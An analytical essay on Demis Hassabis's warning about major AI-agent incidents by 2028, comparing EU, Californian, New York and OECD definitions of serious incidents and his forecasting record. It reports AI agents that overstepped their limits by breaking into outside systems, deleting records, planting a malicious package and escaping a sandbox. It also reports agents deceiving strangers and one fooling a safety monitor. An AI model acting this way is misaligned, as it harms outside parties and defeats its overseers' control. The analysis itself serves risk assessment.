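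This was the least harmful case in the table and technically the simplest, since anyone can fill in a public form. A false tip that got through could still have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The case also weakens Anthropic's September argument that the misconduct in its hacking incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Unlike in the other cases, nobody had told Claude to attack anything. It was doing chores on websites, as many paying customers now ask agents to do, and it still deceived an outside organisation.

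### Whether "not major" is fair

Hassabis's description is fair if judged by damage. The record up to 14 October contains no deaths, no failure of an essential service and no known large financial loss. Opus 4.7's victim lost records and had its users' private data exposed, and may well consider that major, but companies routinely suffer break-ins of that size without outsiders noticing.

Even a successful attack on the open-source project would probably have done little harm. AISI describes the tool as publicly used, but each release had only two or three downloads, according to Mythos 5's answers, and the researchers accept that the numbers were tiny. The PyPI package got less press attention but reached more machines.

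AISI and Anthropic nevertheless call these incidents serious. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) uses the phrase "serious incident" in the same sentence that reports no harm resulted. AFP reports Hassabis as saying that the incidents were not serious. That doesn't mean he disputes the evaluators' facts, because he was talking about consequences and they were talking about conduct. An agent that deceives strangers for a day and a half to finish an exercise is alarming whether or not the strangers believe it.

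Hassabis's claim that the damage was small is more convincing than his explanation that the systems aren't that powerful yet. Some of the evidence supports the explanation. Mythos 5 failed to persuade one alert maintainer, and in AISI's simulated challenges it held back mainly when it met a practical obstacle. Such obstacles would stop a more capable agent less often. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

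But weakness doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did so little inside a security vendor's database, or why Opus 4.7 did no worse once it had a company's user data. In Anthropic's cases the agents pursued only the flag. They got in with what Axios reported were basic hacking techniques. A criminal with the same access could have sold the data or demanded a ransom. The damage stayed small partly because the agents had a narrow goal. That goal doesn't depend on computing power, and a different user could change it at once. Hassabis's reasoning therefore works better for agents that overstep by accident than for people who misuse them, since serious misuse might not require stronger systems.

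More powerful models don't automatically make accidental incidents worse. In AISI's simulations, attack rates rose with each new OpenAI model, but Anthropic's rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell sharply. At least part of that fall may reflect better training, which is consistent with the condition in Hassabis's warning that the outcome depends on how much work companies do.

The main weakness of the "not major" judgment is that nearly everything known about the harm comes from the organisations that built the models or ran the tests. Anthropic and AISI have both agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, review their cases, but those reviews weren't available when Hassabis spoke. The absence of cases from ordinary use is also limited reassurance, because the big searches covered mainly test and training records. If an agent harms someone while working for a customer, the evidence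 may be in logs that no safety team reads. Even a review of those logs might miss the harm. When Anthropic ran a new monitor for reckless behaviour over the record of Mythos 5's PyPI attack, the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and raised no alarm.

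## What would count as a serious incident

Hassabis did not say what would count as a serious incident, so anyone checking his forecast has to set a threshold. He said the incidents so far "aren't that major", so a major one must do more harm than any incident made public by 14 October 2026. The worst known cases by then were Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records and Mythos 5's malicious package. Neither is known to have injured anyone or stopped an essential service.

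"More harm than before" is an easy standard to meet, though. If an agent deleted twice as many records at another firm next spring, that would meet it, but hardly anyone outside the firm would notice. People usually call an event major when it affects many people or costs a great deal, and Hassabis presumably meant that too.

Hassabis attributed the small damage to weak systems, so he evidently expected the major incidents to come from more powerful agents. An agent's power would be a poor test of whether an incident was major. If a gang shut down a port in 2027 with a two-year-old model, Hassabis's explanation would be wrong, but few people would deny that the incident was major. Scorers would also find it harder to agree on how powerful the agent was than on how much damage it did.

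The News International reports that Hassabis wanted to borrow ideas from fields such as biology and the nuclear sector to secure AI systems. Safety work in those fields largely aims to prevent rare accidents that could kill many people, so he may have been thinking of harm on that scale. This is only weak evidence, because the same methods also help against smaller failures.

### The energy and water example

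In Dublin, Hassabis gave no concrete example of a disaster, but he had given one at a San Francisco conference in December 2025. He spoke then of "catastrophic outcomes", and Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* gives cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure as the example. He said this was "probably almost already happening now", perhaps without very sophisticated AI, and called it "the most obvious vulnerable vector".

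The example doesn't fully fit the Dublin forecast. "Catastrophic" is a stronger word than "major", and a power cut across one county could be major without being catastrophic. If such attacks were almost happening in 2025, an attack alone can't be the threshold either. Intruders can spend months inside a water company's network without interrupting the water supply, and the catastrophe would be the loss of that supply.

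Axios also places the remark in a passage about bad actors, so Hassabis was apparently talking about people using AI to attack utilities, whereas the incidents he discussed in Dublin mostly involved agents that overstepped. The example is still useful as the severe end of the range. If agents cut off a city's water in 2027, nearly everyone would agree that the warning had come true, but a much less severe incident could also fulfill it.

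### Legal and institutional definitions

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have decided which AI incidents companies must report. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has proposed definitions for international use. All of these texts predate Hassabis's Dublin speech, so they were not written to support or rebut his warning.

**The EU's AI Act.** Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

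- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as of 30 July 2026. The European Union amended the Act that month but did not change this definition. One death meets it, and it sets no monetary threshold. It also has no test for loss of control, so an agent that escapes its operators' control and harms nobody doesn't cause a serious incident.

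The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how companies should interpret these terms. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, but it is the most detailed official interpretation available. A disruption can be serious if it threatens lives or disturbs social and economic activity. "Irreversible" is a much harder test to meet, and the Commission's examples include infrastructure that needs rebuilding, patient data that cannot be reliably restored, and a power substation that would take years to replace.

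The tests for people and property are easier to meet. A condition that prolongs a hospital stay can count as serious harm to health. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or $50 for a $1,000 laptop. The property test mainly measures how badly a single item is damaged, although the Commission adds that scale and monetary value should generally be considered.

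Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to report serious incidents involving their most capable general-purpose models. The code lists the same harms as the Act and adds "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. Signatories have two days to report an irreversible infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms.

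The extra category makes it unclear whether companies must report a breach that causes none of the Act's four harms. Such a breach isn't a serious incident under the Act, and the Act's definition prevails where the code uses a term that the Act defines. A company could therefore argue against reporting a harmless break-in, but an official could argue for it because the code lists the extra category. The code requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control in advance, but doesn't make it a separate reporting category.

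**California's SB 53.** This law, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the law, harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes about is a "critical safety incident" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in a particular way, such as by evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

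Some much smaller events also qualify. A single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from a developer losing control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights. A model can also cause a critical safety incident without hurting anyone if it deceives its developer to get around controls, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's list of definitions doesn't include "loss of control", so a court may have to decide what counts.

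The figure of 50 people is a political compromise. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later limited some of the categories to events that cause actual harm, according to another Assembly analysis.

**New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way as California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. This exclusion matters because news of a bad incident could cut a company's market value by billions without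 any property being damaged.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out a scale for the OECD. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. An incident causes actual harm, however small, to people's health or rights, or to infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. The definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU's wording. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope. Financial losses count as harm to property, and several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

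The next table compares the tests.

| Definition | Deaths and injuries | Damage | Disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | one death or serious harm to one person's health | serious harm to property or the environment, no fixed sum | serious and irreversible, to critical infrastructure | no separate test |
| EU code of practice, reportable incident | as in the Act | as in the Act | as in the Act, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | no separate test, but a model copying out its own weights is a breach |
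| California and New York, critical safety incident | more than 50 killed or seriously injured, or one person hurt through loss of control or stolen weights | more than $1 billion in one incident | no separate test | counts if it hurts someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| OECD, incident | any injury | any harm to property, including financial loss | any, to critical infrastructure | no separate test |
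| OECD, serious incident | one death or serious harm to health | serious harm to property, communities or the environment | serious and irreversible, to critical infrastructure | no separate test |
| OECD, disaster | no number | no sum | a community or society may be unable to cope | no separate test |

### Three test cases

One real case and two invented ones show how much these definitions differ. The real case is the British institute's July 2026 test, in which agents tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. Investigators found no resulting harm.

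In the invented hospital case, a software contractor uses an agent for maintenance. The agent breaks into a network of six hospitals serving 300,000 people to get a password it needs, and disables their records system. For two days, staff work on paper, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, until technicians restore everything from backups. The hospitals lose $30 million, and no patient is known to have been harmed.

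In the invented cloud case, an unsupervised agent looking for computing power breaks into a cloud company and deletes customers' files to make room for its own work. The customers lose data worth $1.4 billion and $600 million in sales, or $2 billion in total, but nobody is hurt.

| Definition | UK test | Hospital case | Cloud case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | doubtful, more likely a hazard | yes | yes |
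| OECD, serious incident | no | only if a patient suffers serious harm | yes |
| OECD, disaster | no | probably not | probably not |
| EU AI Act | no | only if a patient suffers serious harm | probably |
| EU code of practice | arguable | yes, if a breach alone is enough | yes |
| California and New York | no | only if it injures someone | yes |

The hospital case, in which six hospitals had no working records for two days, would probably not meet the EU's infrastructure test, because technicians recovered the data. If the backups had failed, the loss of patient data would match one of the Commission's examples of irreversible disruption. The case could also meet the health test if a single patient's condition worsened because of a postponed operation. The legal label therefore depends on the backups or on one patient's recovery, although a local newspaper would call the incident serious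 either way.

Under California's law, an incident qualifies if an uncontrolled agent causes even one minor injury, but the $1 billion damage threshold applies to each incident separately. Forty incidents like the hospital case would cost $1.2 billion in total, yet none would reach that threshold. If a gang had ordered the same attack and the agent had followed its instructions, there would be no loss of control, and the attack would qualify only if it caused more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage.

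The cloud case qualifies under California's law because the law covers intangible property and the lost data alone is worth more than $1 billion. If the customers had instead lost $600 million in data and $1.4 billion in sales, lawyers could dispute whether lost sales count as property damage.

The UK test comes closest to meeting California's rule on deception. The institute designed the test to compare simulated networks, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not have applied. But the rule covers only deception of the model's developer, and the agent lied to strangers.

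Under the loosest of these readings, the kind of incident Hassabis forecast had already happened. The British attack failed, so it is hard to call it a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic's own cases fit better, since Opus 4.7 got into a real company's systems and deleted records there. A similar break-in on 15 October 2026 would have made the forecast true within a day. Hassabis can't have meant the forecast this loosely, because he had just described such incidents as not that major.

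Under the strictest definitions of a serious incident, the forecast could remain false well past 2028 even if agents halted operations at a few hospitals every month, as long as nobody was injured. Using different definitions, someone who believed the warning and someone who dismissed it could both truthfully say they had been right about the same two years.

Official labels would also be hard to use because the public may not see them. Both states exempt companies' reports from public-records laws. State officials will produce anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York, according to AGORA and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). These might show that a critical safety incident had occurred but not which one. In the EU, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, according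 to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Official findings may therefore be scarce for the first half of the forecast window.

### Whether misuse counts

There is a good case for excluding misuse. Hassabis said that incidents like this year's could become major, and criminals don't need an agent that oversteps. Criminals are also adopting AI, and most large hacks will probably soon involve it, even if only for writing emails. If any AI-assisted ransomware attack could fulfil the forecast, we would learn very little about agents from it coming true.

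His quoted words, however, are broad enough to cover an AI agent used by a criminal, and in Delhi he had named malicious users as a major risk. He also asked both governments and companies to do more, which suggests he was not thinking only of laboratory tests.

The published definitions mostly include misuse. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as a form of use. The Commission's draft covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Providers could hardly call hacking unforeseeable, because the code of practice already lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks they must assess. California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of who started them.

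California's wording offers a sensible test. An incident should count if an agent breaks in and does the damage largely by itself, even if a criminal picked the target, but not if a human hacker does the work and asks a chatbot for help with the code. By this test, Hassabis's energy and water example falls within his forecast only if agents carry out the attack.

Scorers should still record loss of control and misuse separately, because they call for different defences and the Dublin remarks are firmer evidence of what Hassabis expected about agents that overstep than about misuse. When investigators cannot tell whether a criminal's agent exceeded its instructions, the case should count as misuse, because a person set out to do harm.

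### Low, middle and high thresholds

The thresholds below are based on harm to people outside the organisation that runs the agent. An incident qualifies for a row if it meets any one of that row's tests.

| Threshold | People | Damage | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | one person seriously injured | more than $10 million | an essential service for at least 10,000 people stops for six hours |
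| Middle | one death, or ten people seriously injured | more than $100 million | an essential service for at least 100,000 people stops for 24 hours |
| High | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | a city or region cannot cope without outside help |

The low threshold is meant to be slightly more severe than any incident recorded by 14 October 2026. Its injury test is close to the EU's, but it omits the EU's requirement that a disruption be irreversible, which hardly any cyberattack would meet. No public account of the earlier incidents mentions a loss close to the $10 million set by the damage test. If the victim in the Opus 4.7 incident turns out to have lost more than that, the damage test will be too low to show that incidents have become worse.

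The middle threshold best matches "major". The hospital case would cross it through disruption alone, as it should, since most people would consider two days of paralysed hospitals a major incident. The exact figures are a matter of judgement, and $50 million or $200 million would also be reasonable, provided the figure was chosen before the incident.

The high threshold combines California's figures with the OECD's idea of a disaster. It fits the word "catastrophic", which Hassabis used in San Francisco but is not reported to have used in Dublin. The cloud case and a long failure of a city's water supply would both cross it. The UK test crosses none of the three thresholds.

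Damage here includes repair costs, stolen money, lost data and lost sales, but not falls in share prices. Including lost sales may make this test looser than California's, but victims often publish a single figure for their losses, and outsiders would struggle to separate out the lost sales. Several break-ins count as one incident if the same agent, or agents working together, carried them out in one campaign. Near misses don't count, however alarming the agent's conduct, because Hassabis judged the year's incidents by their consequences.

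That last rule leaves out something many safety researchers would consider very serious. A model might copy its weights to outside computers and run there for weeks, outside its developer's control, without damaging anything. This would cross none of these thresholds, so anyone mainly worried about it would need to forecast it separately.

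## How the warning fits his other predictions

Hassabis has made public predictions about AI for years, but he is not known to have put a date on hacking by AI agents before Dublin. His earlier forecasts therefore can't be used to test the warning directly. They do show how long he tends to stick to a predicted date, and whether a major incident by the end of 2028 fits with his other predictions.

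### His dates for AGI

Most of his dated forecasts are about AGI. In June 2025 a WIRED interviewer reminded him that DeepMind had started 15 years earlier with something like a 20-year mission. Hassabis called it "pretty much dead on track" and gave maybe a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years, according to the transcript at Askhoma. He had sounded more confident a few months before, when he told Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology that AGI was "probably three to five years away".

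In San Francisco that December, Hassabis said AGI was 5 to 10 years away. Axios reported that he guessed it would take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program).

Reports differ on the AGI forecast he gave in India in February 2026. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years", and a later video from Business Today also gives five. Both quotations appear with a remark about a "threshold moment", so he may have given much the same speech twice with different numbers, or a reporter may have misheard him. His other forecasts don't settle which is right, because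 the longer range fits what he had said in December and the shorter one fits what he said in April. Business Today also summarised five to eight years as "by the end of the decade", which is wrong, since that range only begins in 2031.

By May he was predicting AGI in 2030, "either plus or minus a year", as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026). He told an audience at Stanford the same thing that week, although the automated transcript that McDowell (2026) published gives the year as "20, 30", which readers could mistake for 20 or 30 years. The transcript came out on 18 June, which probably explains why 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, treats the Stanford remark as a new, shorter forecast made in June.

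Hassabis's latest AGI prediction appeared eight days after the Dublin summit, in reports of a Wall Street Journal profile. Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he now expected AGI in two to three years and had said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Dates implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
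| early 2025 | probably three to five years away | 2028 to 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| June 2025 | maybe a 50% chance in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 | Askhoma |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | December 2030 to December 2035 | Axios |
| February 2026 | maybe in five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 | Business Today |
| February 2026 | maybe within five years | by February 2031 | Outlook Business |
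| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Fast Company Middle East |
| October 2026 | two to three years away | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the near end of Hassabis's predicted range for AGI moved 26 months earlier and the far end more than six years earlier. Most press reports described a smaller change, from "three to five years" to "two to three", because they compared his latest range with the one he gave in the spring. But the range he gave Kantrowitz in early 2025 already included all of his latest one, and between the two he pushed his estimate back by several years.

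Some of that may be loose talk, since podcast guests don't choose carefully between "probably" and "maybe 50%". He also had reasons for the recent change. In December he still thought a breakthrough or two was missing, but in May he told Axios he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He doesn't seem to have made the target easier. In early 2025 his benchmark was whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. Kanchwala describes a more precise version, in which a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

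Still, he has at least twice moved his central forecast by more than a year within a few months. The dates in the Dublin warning, which he gave in a passing remark, are probably no firmer.

### His dates for harm

Hassabis has made fewer dated forecasts of harm, and he worded them more loosely. In May he predicted that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats over the next 12 to 18 months, according to Fast Company Middle East. He also called the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. Axios interpreted this as a stress test for society, but he did not say what might go wrong.

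In July he told Axios that within 18 months open-source models, which anyone can download, could have then-current hacking capabilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, beyond any government's control. In an essay published the same day, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he treated cybersecurity as an existing problem and wrote that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge". He listed keeping control of self-improving agents last, as something "on the horizon".

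He described a similar sequence in an interview with the news site Semafor, quoted in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. He expected biological, nuclear and other risks "maybe in the next couple of years". The newsletter's heading omits the "maybe" and gives the timeframe as "in 2 to 3 years".

| When he spoke | Event | Window | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
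| December 2025 | cyberattacks on energy and water | "almost already happening" | none | Axios |
| May 2026 | AI accelerates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | by May to November 2027 | none | Fast Company Middle East |
| mid-2026 | biological, nuclear and other risks | by about mid-2028 | none | The AI Corner |
| July 2026 | open models have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities | by 14 January 2028 | none | Axios |
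| July 2026 | people struggle to control self-improving agents | "on the horizon" | if safeguards aren't robust | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | major incidents involving agents | by 31 December 2028 | if companies and governments don't do more on security | The News International |

The dated forecasts from May and July are mainly about what AI will be able to do or help people do, while the Dublin warning is about incidents. That probably explains why the Dublin warning has a condition and the others mostly don't. Better security at a hospital won't stop an open model from learning to hack, but it may keep the model out of the hospital's systems.

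His other remarks suggest that he thought the condition was likely to be met as things stood. At Stanford he said the laboratories were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make a system safe loses ground to one that just releases it. In his July essay he wrote that the field needed time and space to get the next step right and that "we aren't doing that". If he still believed this in October, his warning described the course the industry was already on. But he also told the Stanford audience that he was very optimistic about humanity getting AI right, so we can't infer a probability for either outcome from his remarks.

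### Whether the dates fit together

The Dublin dates fit reasonably well with his other forecasts of harm. If by January 2028 open models can hack as well as he fears, criminals will have almost a year to cause a major incident before the end of 2028. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so criminals could still use one to cause a major incident even if every large laboratory fixed its test environments.

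He also mostly expects the incidents to come before AGI. In May he forecast that AGI would arrive in 2029 at the earliest, after the window he gave in Dublin. Under his October forecast, it could arrive from late October 2028, about ten weeks before that window closes. The overlap hardly matters for the warning, because agents don't need all the capabilities of a human brain to shut down a water company. Fast Company Middle East notes that Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away. A person could agree with Ng and still accept everything Hassabis said in Dublin.

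Between May and October, Hassabis moved his forecast for AGI roughly a year closer, but his forecast for harm stayed about the same distance away. He spoke of a year to a year and a half in May, 18 months in July and the next couple of years in October. If stronger systems bring both AGI and worse incidents, as his explanation in Dublin implies, the forecast for harm should have moved closer too.

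He may expect defences to improve along with the attackers, which would push his predicted dates back. More likely, he uses "18 months" and "a couple of years" to mean "soon". The threats he named changed from one interview to the next, but the timeframes hardly did. If he were still saying "the next couple of years" in late 2027, it would be a bad sign for the forecast, because the predicted date would have kept moving back.

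### Three warning shots

Hassabis had used the phrase before Dublin, about Anthropic's model Mythos in May and about cyber risks in July. He also told Semafor that cyber was "just a kind of warning shot for humanity" and that biological and nuclear dangers would follow.

In October Hassabis used the same phrase as in the summer, but he now meant break-ins that AI agents had carried out, which he saw as a sign of worse incidents of the same kind. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs only after his July interview with Axios, so the Dublin warning was more than a repeat of his summer message.

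The phrase "warning shot" covered a capable model in May and a string of break-ins in October, so a sceptic could fairly object that it can fit almost any event. But the events did get worse. In May people worried about what a model could do to other people's computers, and by August several companies had admitted that their models had done it.

### From misuse to loss of control

Hassabis's warnings could be read as a shift from worrying about bad actors to worrying about the machines themselves. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he talked mainly about misuse. He asked how to stop bad actors from repurposing the technology and said that agents would become "even more powerful in the wrong hands", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. His December example of attacks on energy and water was also about bad actors. In Dublin, however, he spoke about agents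 that had overstepped.

The change is in emphasis, though. As early as June 2025 he told CNN that he worried about both AI falling into the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails for autonomous models, as Eadicicco and Stewart report in *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*. He named the same two risks in India. He said there that more autonomous systems would be more useful but might end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He made nearly the same argument in Dublin eight months later.

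He does seem to expect trouble sooner from agents that exceed their instructions. In the July essay, control came after biological and nuclear risks. Three months later he thought incidents with agents could become major as early as the following year. He hasn't contradicted himself, because the essay concerned self-improving systems, which are a more distant problem than an agent that guesses passwords during a test. But the summer's disclosures probably persuaded him that ordinary agents could cause trouble sooner than he had thought. If so, he was responding to evidence, which makes the warning more credible.

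### What can already be checked

Very few of these forecasts can be checked yet. His remark in India about unintended behaviour turned out to be right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, a month before he spoke, but Anthropic didn't find the case until August. He deserves only modest credit, because he gave no date and many researchers had been saying the same for years.

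An attack would confirm his December remark about infrastructure, but the remark is nearly impossible to disprove because he qualified it with "almost".

Two of his shorter-term hopes have deadlines at the end of 2026. In July he wanted a new body for testing frontier models to be running, ideally, by then. In Dublin, with eleven weeks left in the year, he was still explaining how a certification process should be built up. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, also planned to start its first human trials in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, and The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reported in the spring that cancer trials were expected later in the year. If both are late, that would suggest he underestimates how long his own projects take. It would be weak evidence of how soon agents will cause serious harm, which doesn't depend on a regulator's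 approval or a company's staff.

The forecast about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats comes due next, in 2027, but people will struggle to agree on whether AI has "accelerated" a threat if nobody carries out an attack. The July forecast about open models is easier to test, because evaluators could give open models the hacking and biology tests they already give closed ones and compare the results with those of the leading closed models of July 2026. It is too early to judge any of his AGI forecasts, since the earliest range begins in 2028.

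The AI Corner supports him with a different kind of record, arguing that Hassabis has been right since 2010 about which research methods would work, including neural networks when most of the field had dismissed them. That is a real achievement, but picking a good research direction is a different skill from judging when accidents will happen. His record also includes a large miss. He told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers worked for language. Their success made chatbots a commercial product and led to the race between companies that he now blames for much of the danger.

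### Whether he gains from alarm

Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months before July promoting his proposed testing body to the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. Alarm about AI helps that campaign. In May he told Axios that some of his terms were deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted people to feel more urgency, and that it was a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot".

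At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were far too certain and that some of their messages might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. Isomorphic Labs, which he also runs, announced $2.1 billion in new funding the week before Google's conference. He also has a commercial interest in security. While promoting Google's new agent, Gemini Spark, in May, he told Fast Company Middle East that a well-known rival, OpenClaw, was "just very insecure" and that he wouldn't recommend it for real work.

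His preferences on regulation also favour companies like his own, at least partly. He told the Stanford audience that the leading laboratories should probably inform the rules, since they can see what is happening at the frontier. In Dublin he backed an international standards body, but he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar limits, according to Стецюк. A week later he told The Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala finds that hard to reconcile with the Dublin warning.

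Hassabis's warning conflicts little with his caution about regulation, since a person can expect serious incidents and still think that a bad law would make things worse. His remarks show that he wants the warning to lead to a particular kind of regulation. In Dublin he asked for certification "proportionate with the risks" that could change quickly, and at Stanford he had said that any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by then.

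The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that the warning makes his own industry look bad. Google sells agents, and its own model had hacked three companies. Someone who only wanted to hold back competitors could have blamed open models, many of which come from smaller firms or from China. But Hassabis told Axios in July that the large laboratories' future closed models would be dangerous too. The Dublin remark wasn't much of an advertisement either, since he said today's systems "aren't that powerful yet".

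He was also worried before he had a proposal to promote. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

Hassabis's motive affects how much anyone should learn from his warning, though it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is high, and a 90% chance that Hassabis would give the warning if it were. If there was also a 60% chance that he would give it when the danger was low, because it helps his campaign, then hearing it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%. If that chance was just 20%, the estimate should rise to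 about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show how having something to gain makes his warning weaker evidence.

The date deserves most of the skepticism. Readers don't need to trust Hassabis to read the published investigations of the summer's incidents or to judge his argument that stronger agents could do more damage. The timing is harder to check from outside. He may have based it on unreleased models that he has seen and cannot describe, or he may have picked a round figure that he thought would get a minister's attention. He also wants governments to act within months, which gives him more reason to name an early date than a late one.

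## What stronger security would have to mean

Hassabis's warning applies only if industry, companies and governments fail to do "more work" on securing AI systems. They had already done some when he spoke. The US government set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models in June 2026, the EU gained powers to enforce its AI Act against the makers of such models in August, and six American companies signed safety pledges at the White House in September. Hassabis presumably knew of all three, so "more" has to mean something beyond what existed on 14 October 2026. His own proposals are the best guide to what he had in mind.

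### Hassabis's suggestions in Dublin

His most concrete suggestion, La Nación reports, was that companies should probably test new models first in sandboxes with no internet connection. That would have prevented most of the year's known cases, in which people had provided a route to the internet or left one open. Even OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a sealed sandbox, could not have reached outside systems if the test machines had had no physical connection to them. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether "offline" means physically disconnected or only blocked by software.

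Offline testing has drawbacks. The agents can't download tools, so someone has to install them beforehand. An offline test also gives a poorer idea of how an agent will behave on the open web, where customers will use it. Mythos 5 kept arguing that real people were part of an exercise, and a model that has only practised on replicas would have better grounds for that argument. Hassabis said offline tests should come first, so he presumably expects companies to test online later, when accidents like this year's could still happen. A sandbox also has no effect on an agent already working for a customer or a criminal.

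He also wanted to borrow safety practices from the nuclear industry, as The Irish Times reported, and from biology. Reporters did not say which practices, but two are obvious candidates. Nuclear engineers build several independent barriers, so that a single failure doesn't release radiation. Biologists handle the most dangerous pathogens only in laboratories at the highest of four safety levels.

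AISI's July test shows why extra barriers matter. Several were missing, which left a suspicious maintainer as the main obstacle. Judging by AISI's replays, an instruction to leave strangers alone might have been enough by itself.

The nuclear comparison works less well after a model is released. Uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, whereas anyone can copy a model once its maker has published it. Laboratory rules can reduce accidents and make theft harder, but they cannot remove an open model from a criminal's computer.

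Hassabis also wanted certification in proportion to risk. An agent that books restaurant tables would presumably need a lighter check than one that adjusts valves at a waterworks. This could keep the most dangerous combinations off the market. But it is hard to sort agents by risk in advance, because customers decide later what to connect them to, and even an agent that was only visiting web pages sent the false murder tip.

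Hassabis hoped for an international body eventually. He had told Axios (2025) that AI rules have "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete, and cited climate policy as evidence that countries cooperate badly. At the Paris summit, held the week of the interview, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement on AI safety that critics already considered too weak. If "more work" required a functioning international body, that condition would be very unlikely to be met by the end of 2028.

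### The standards body he proposed in July

In his July essay, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier models along the lines of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes FINRA as a nonprofit that regulates American brokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would likewise pay most of the new body's costs, which would be high because testing requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent.

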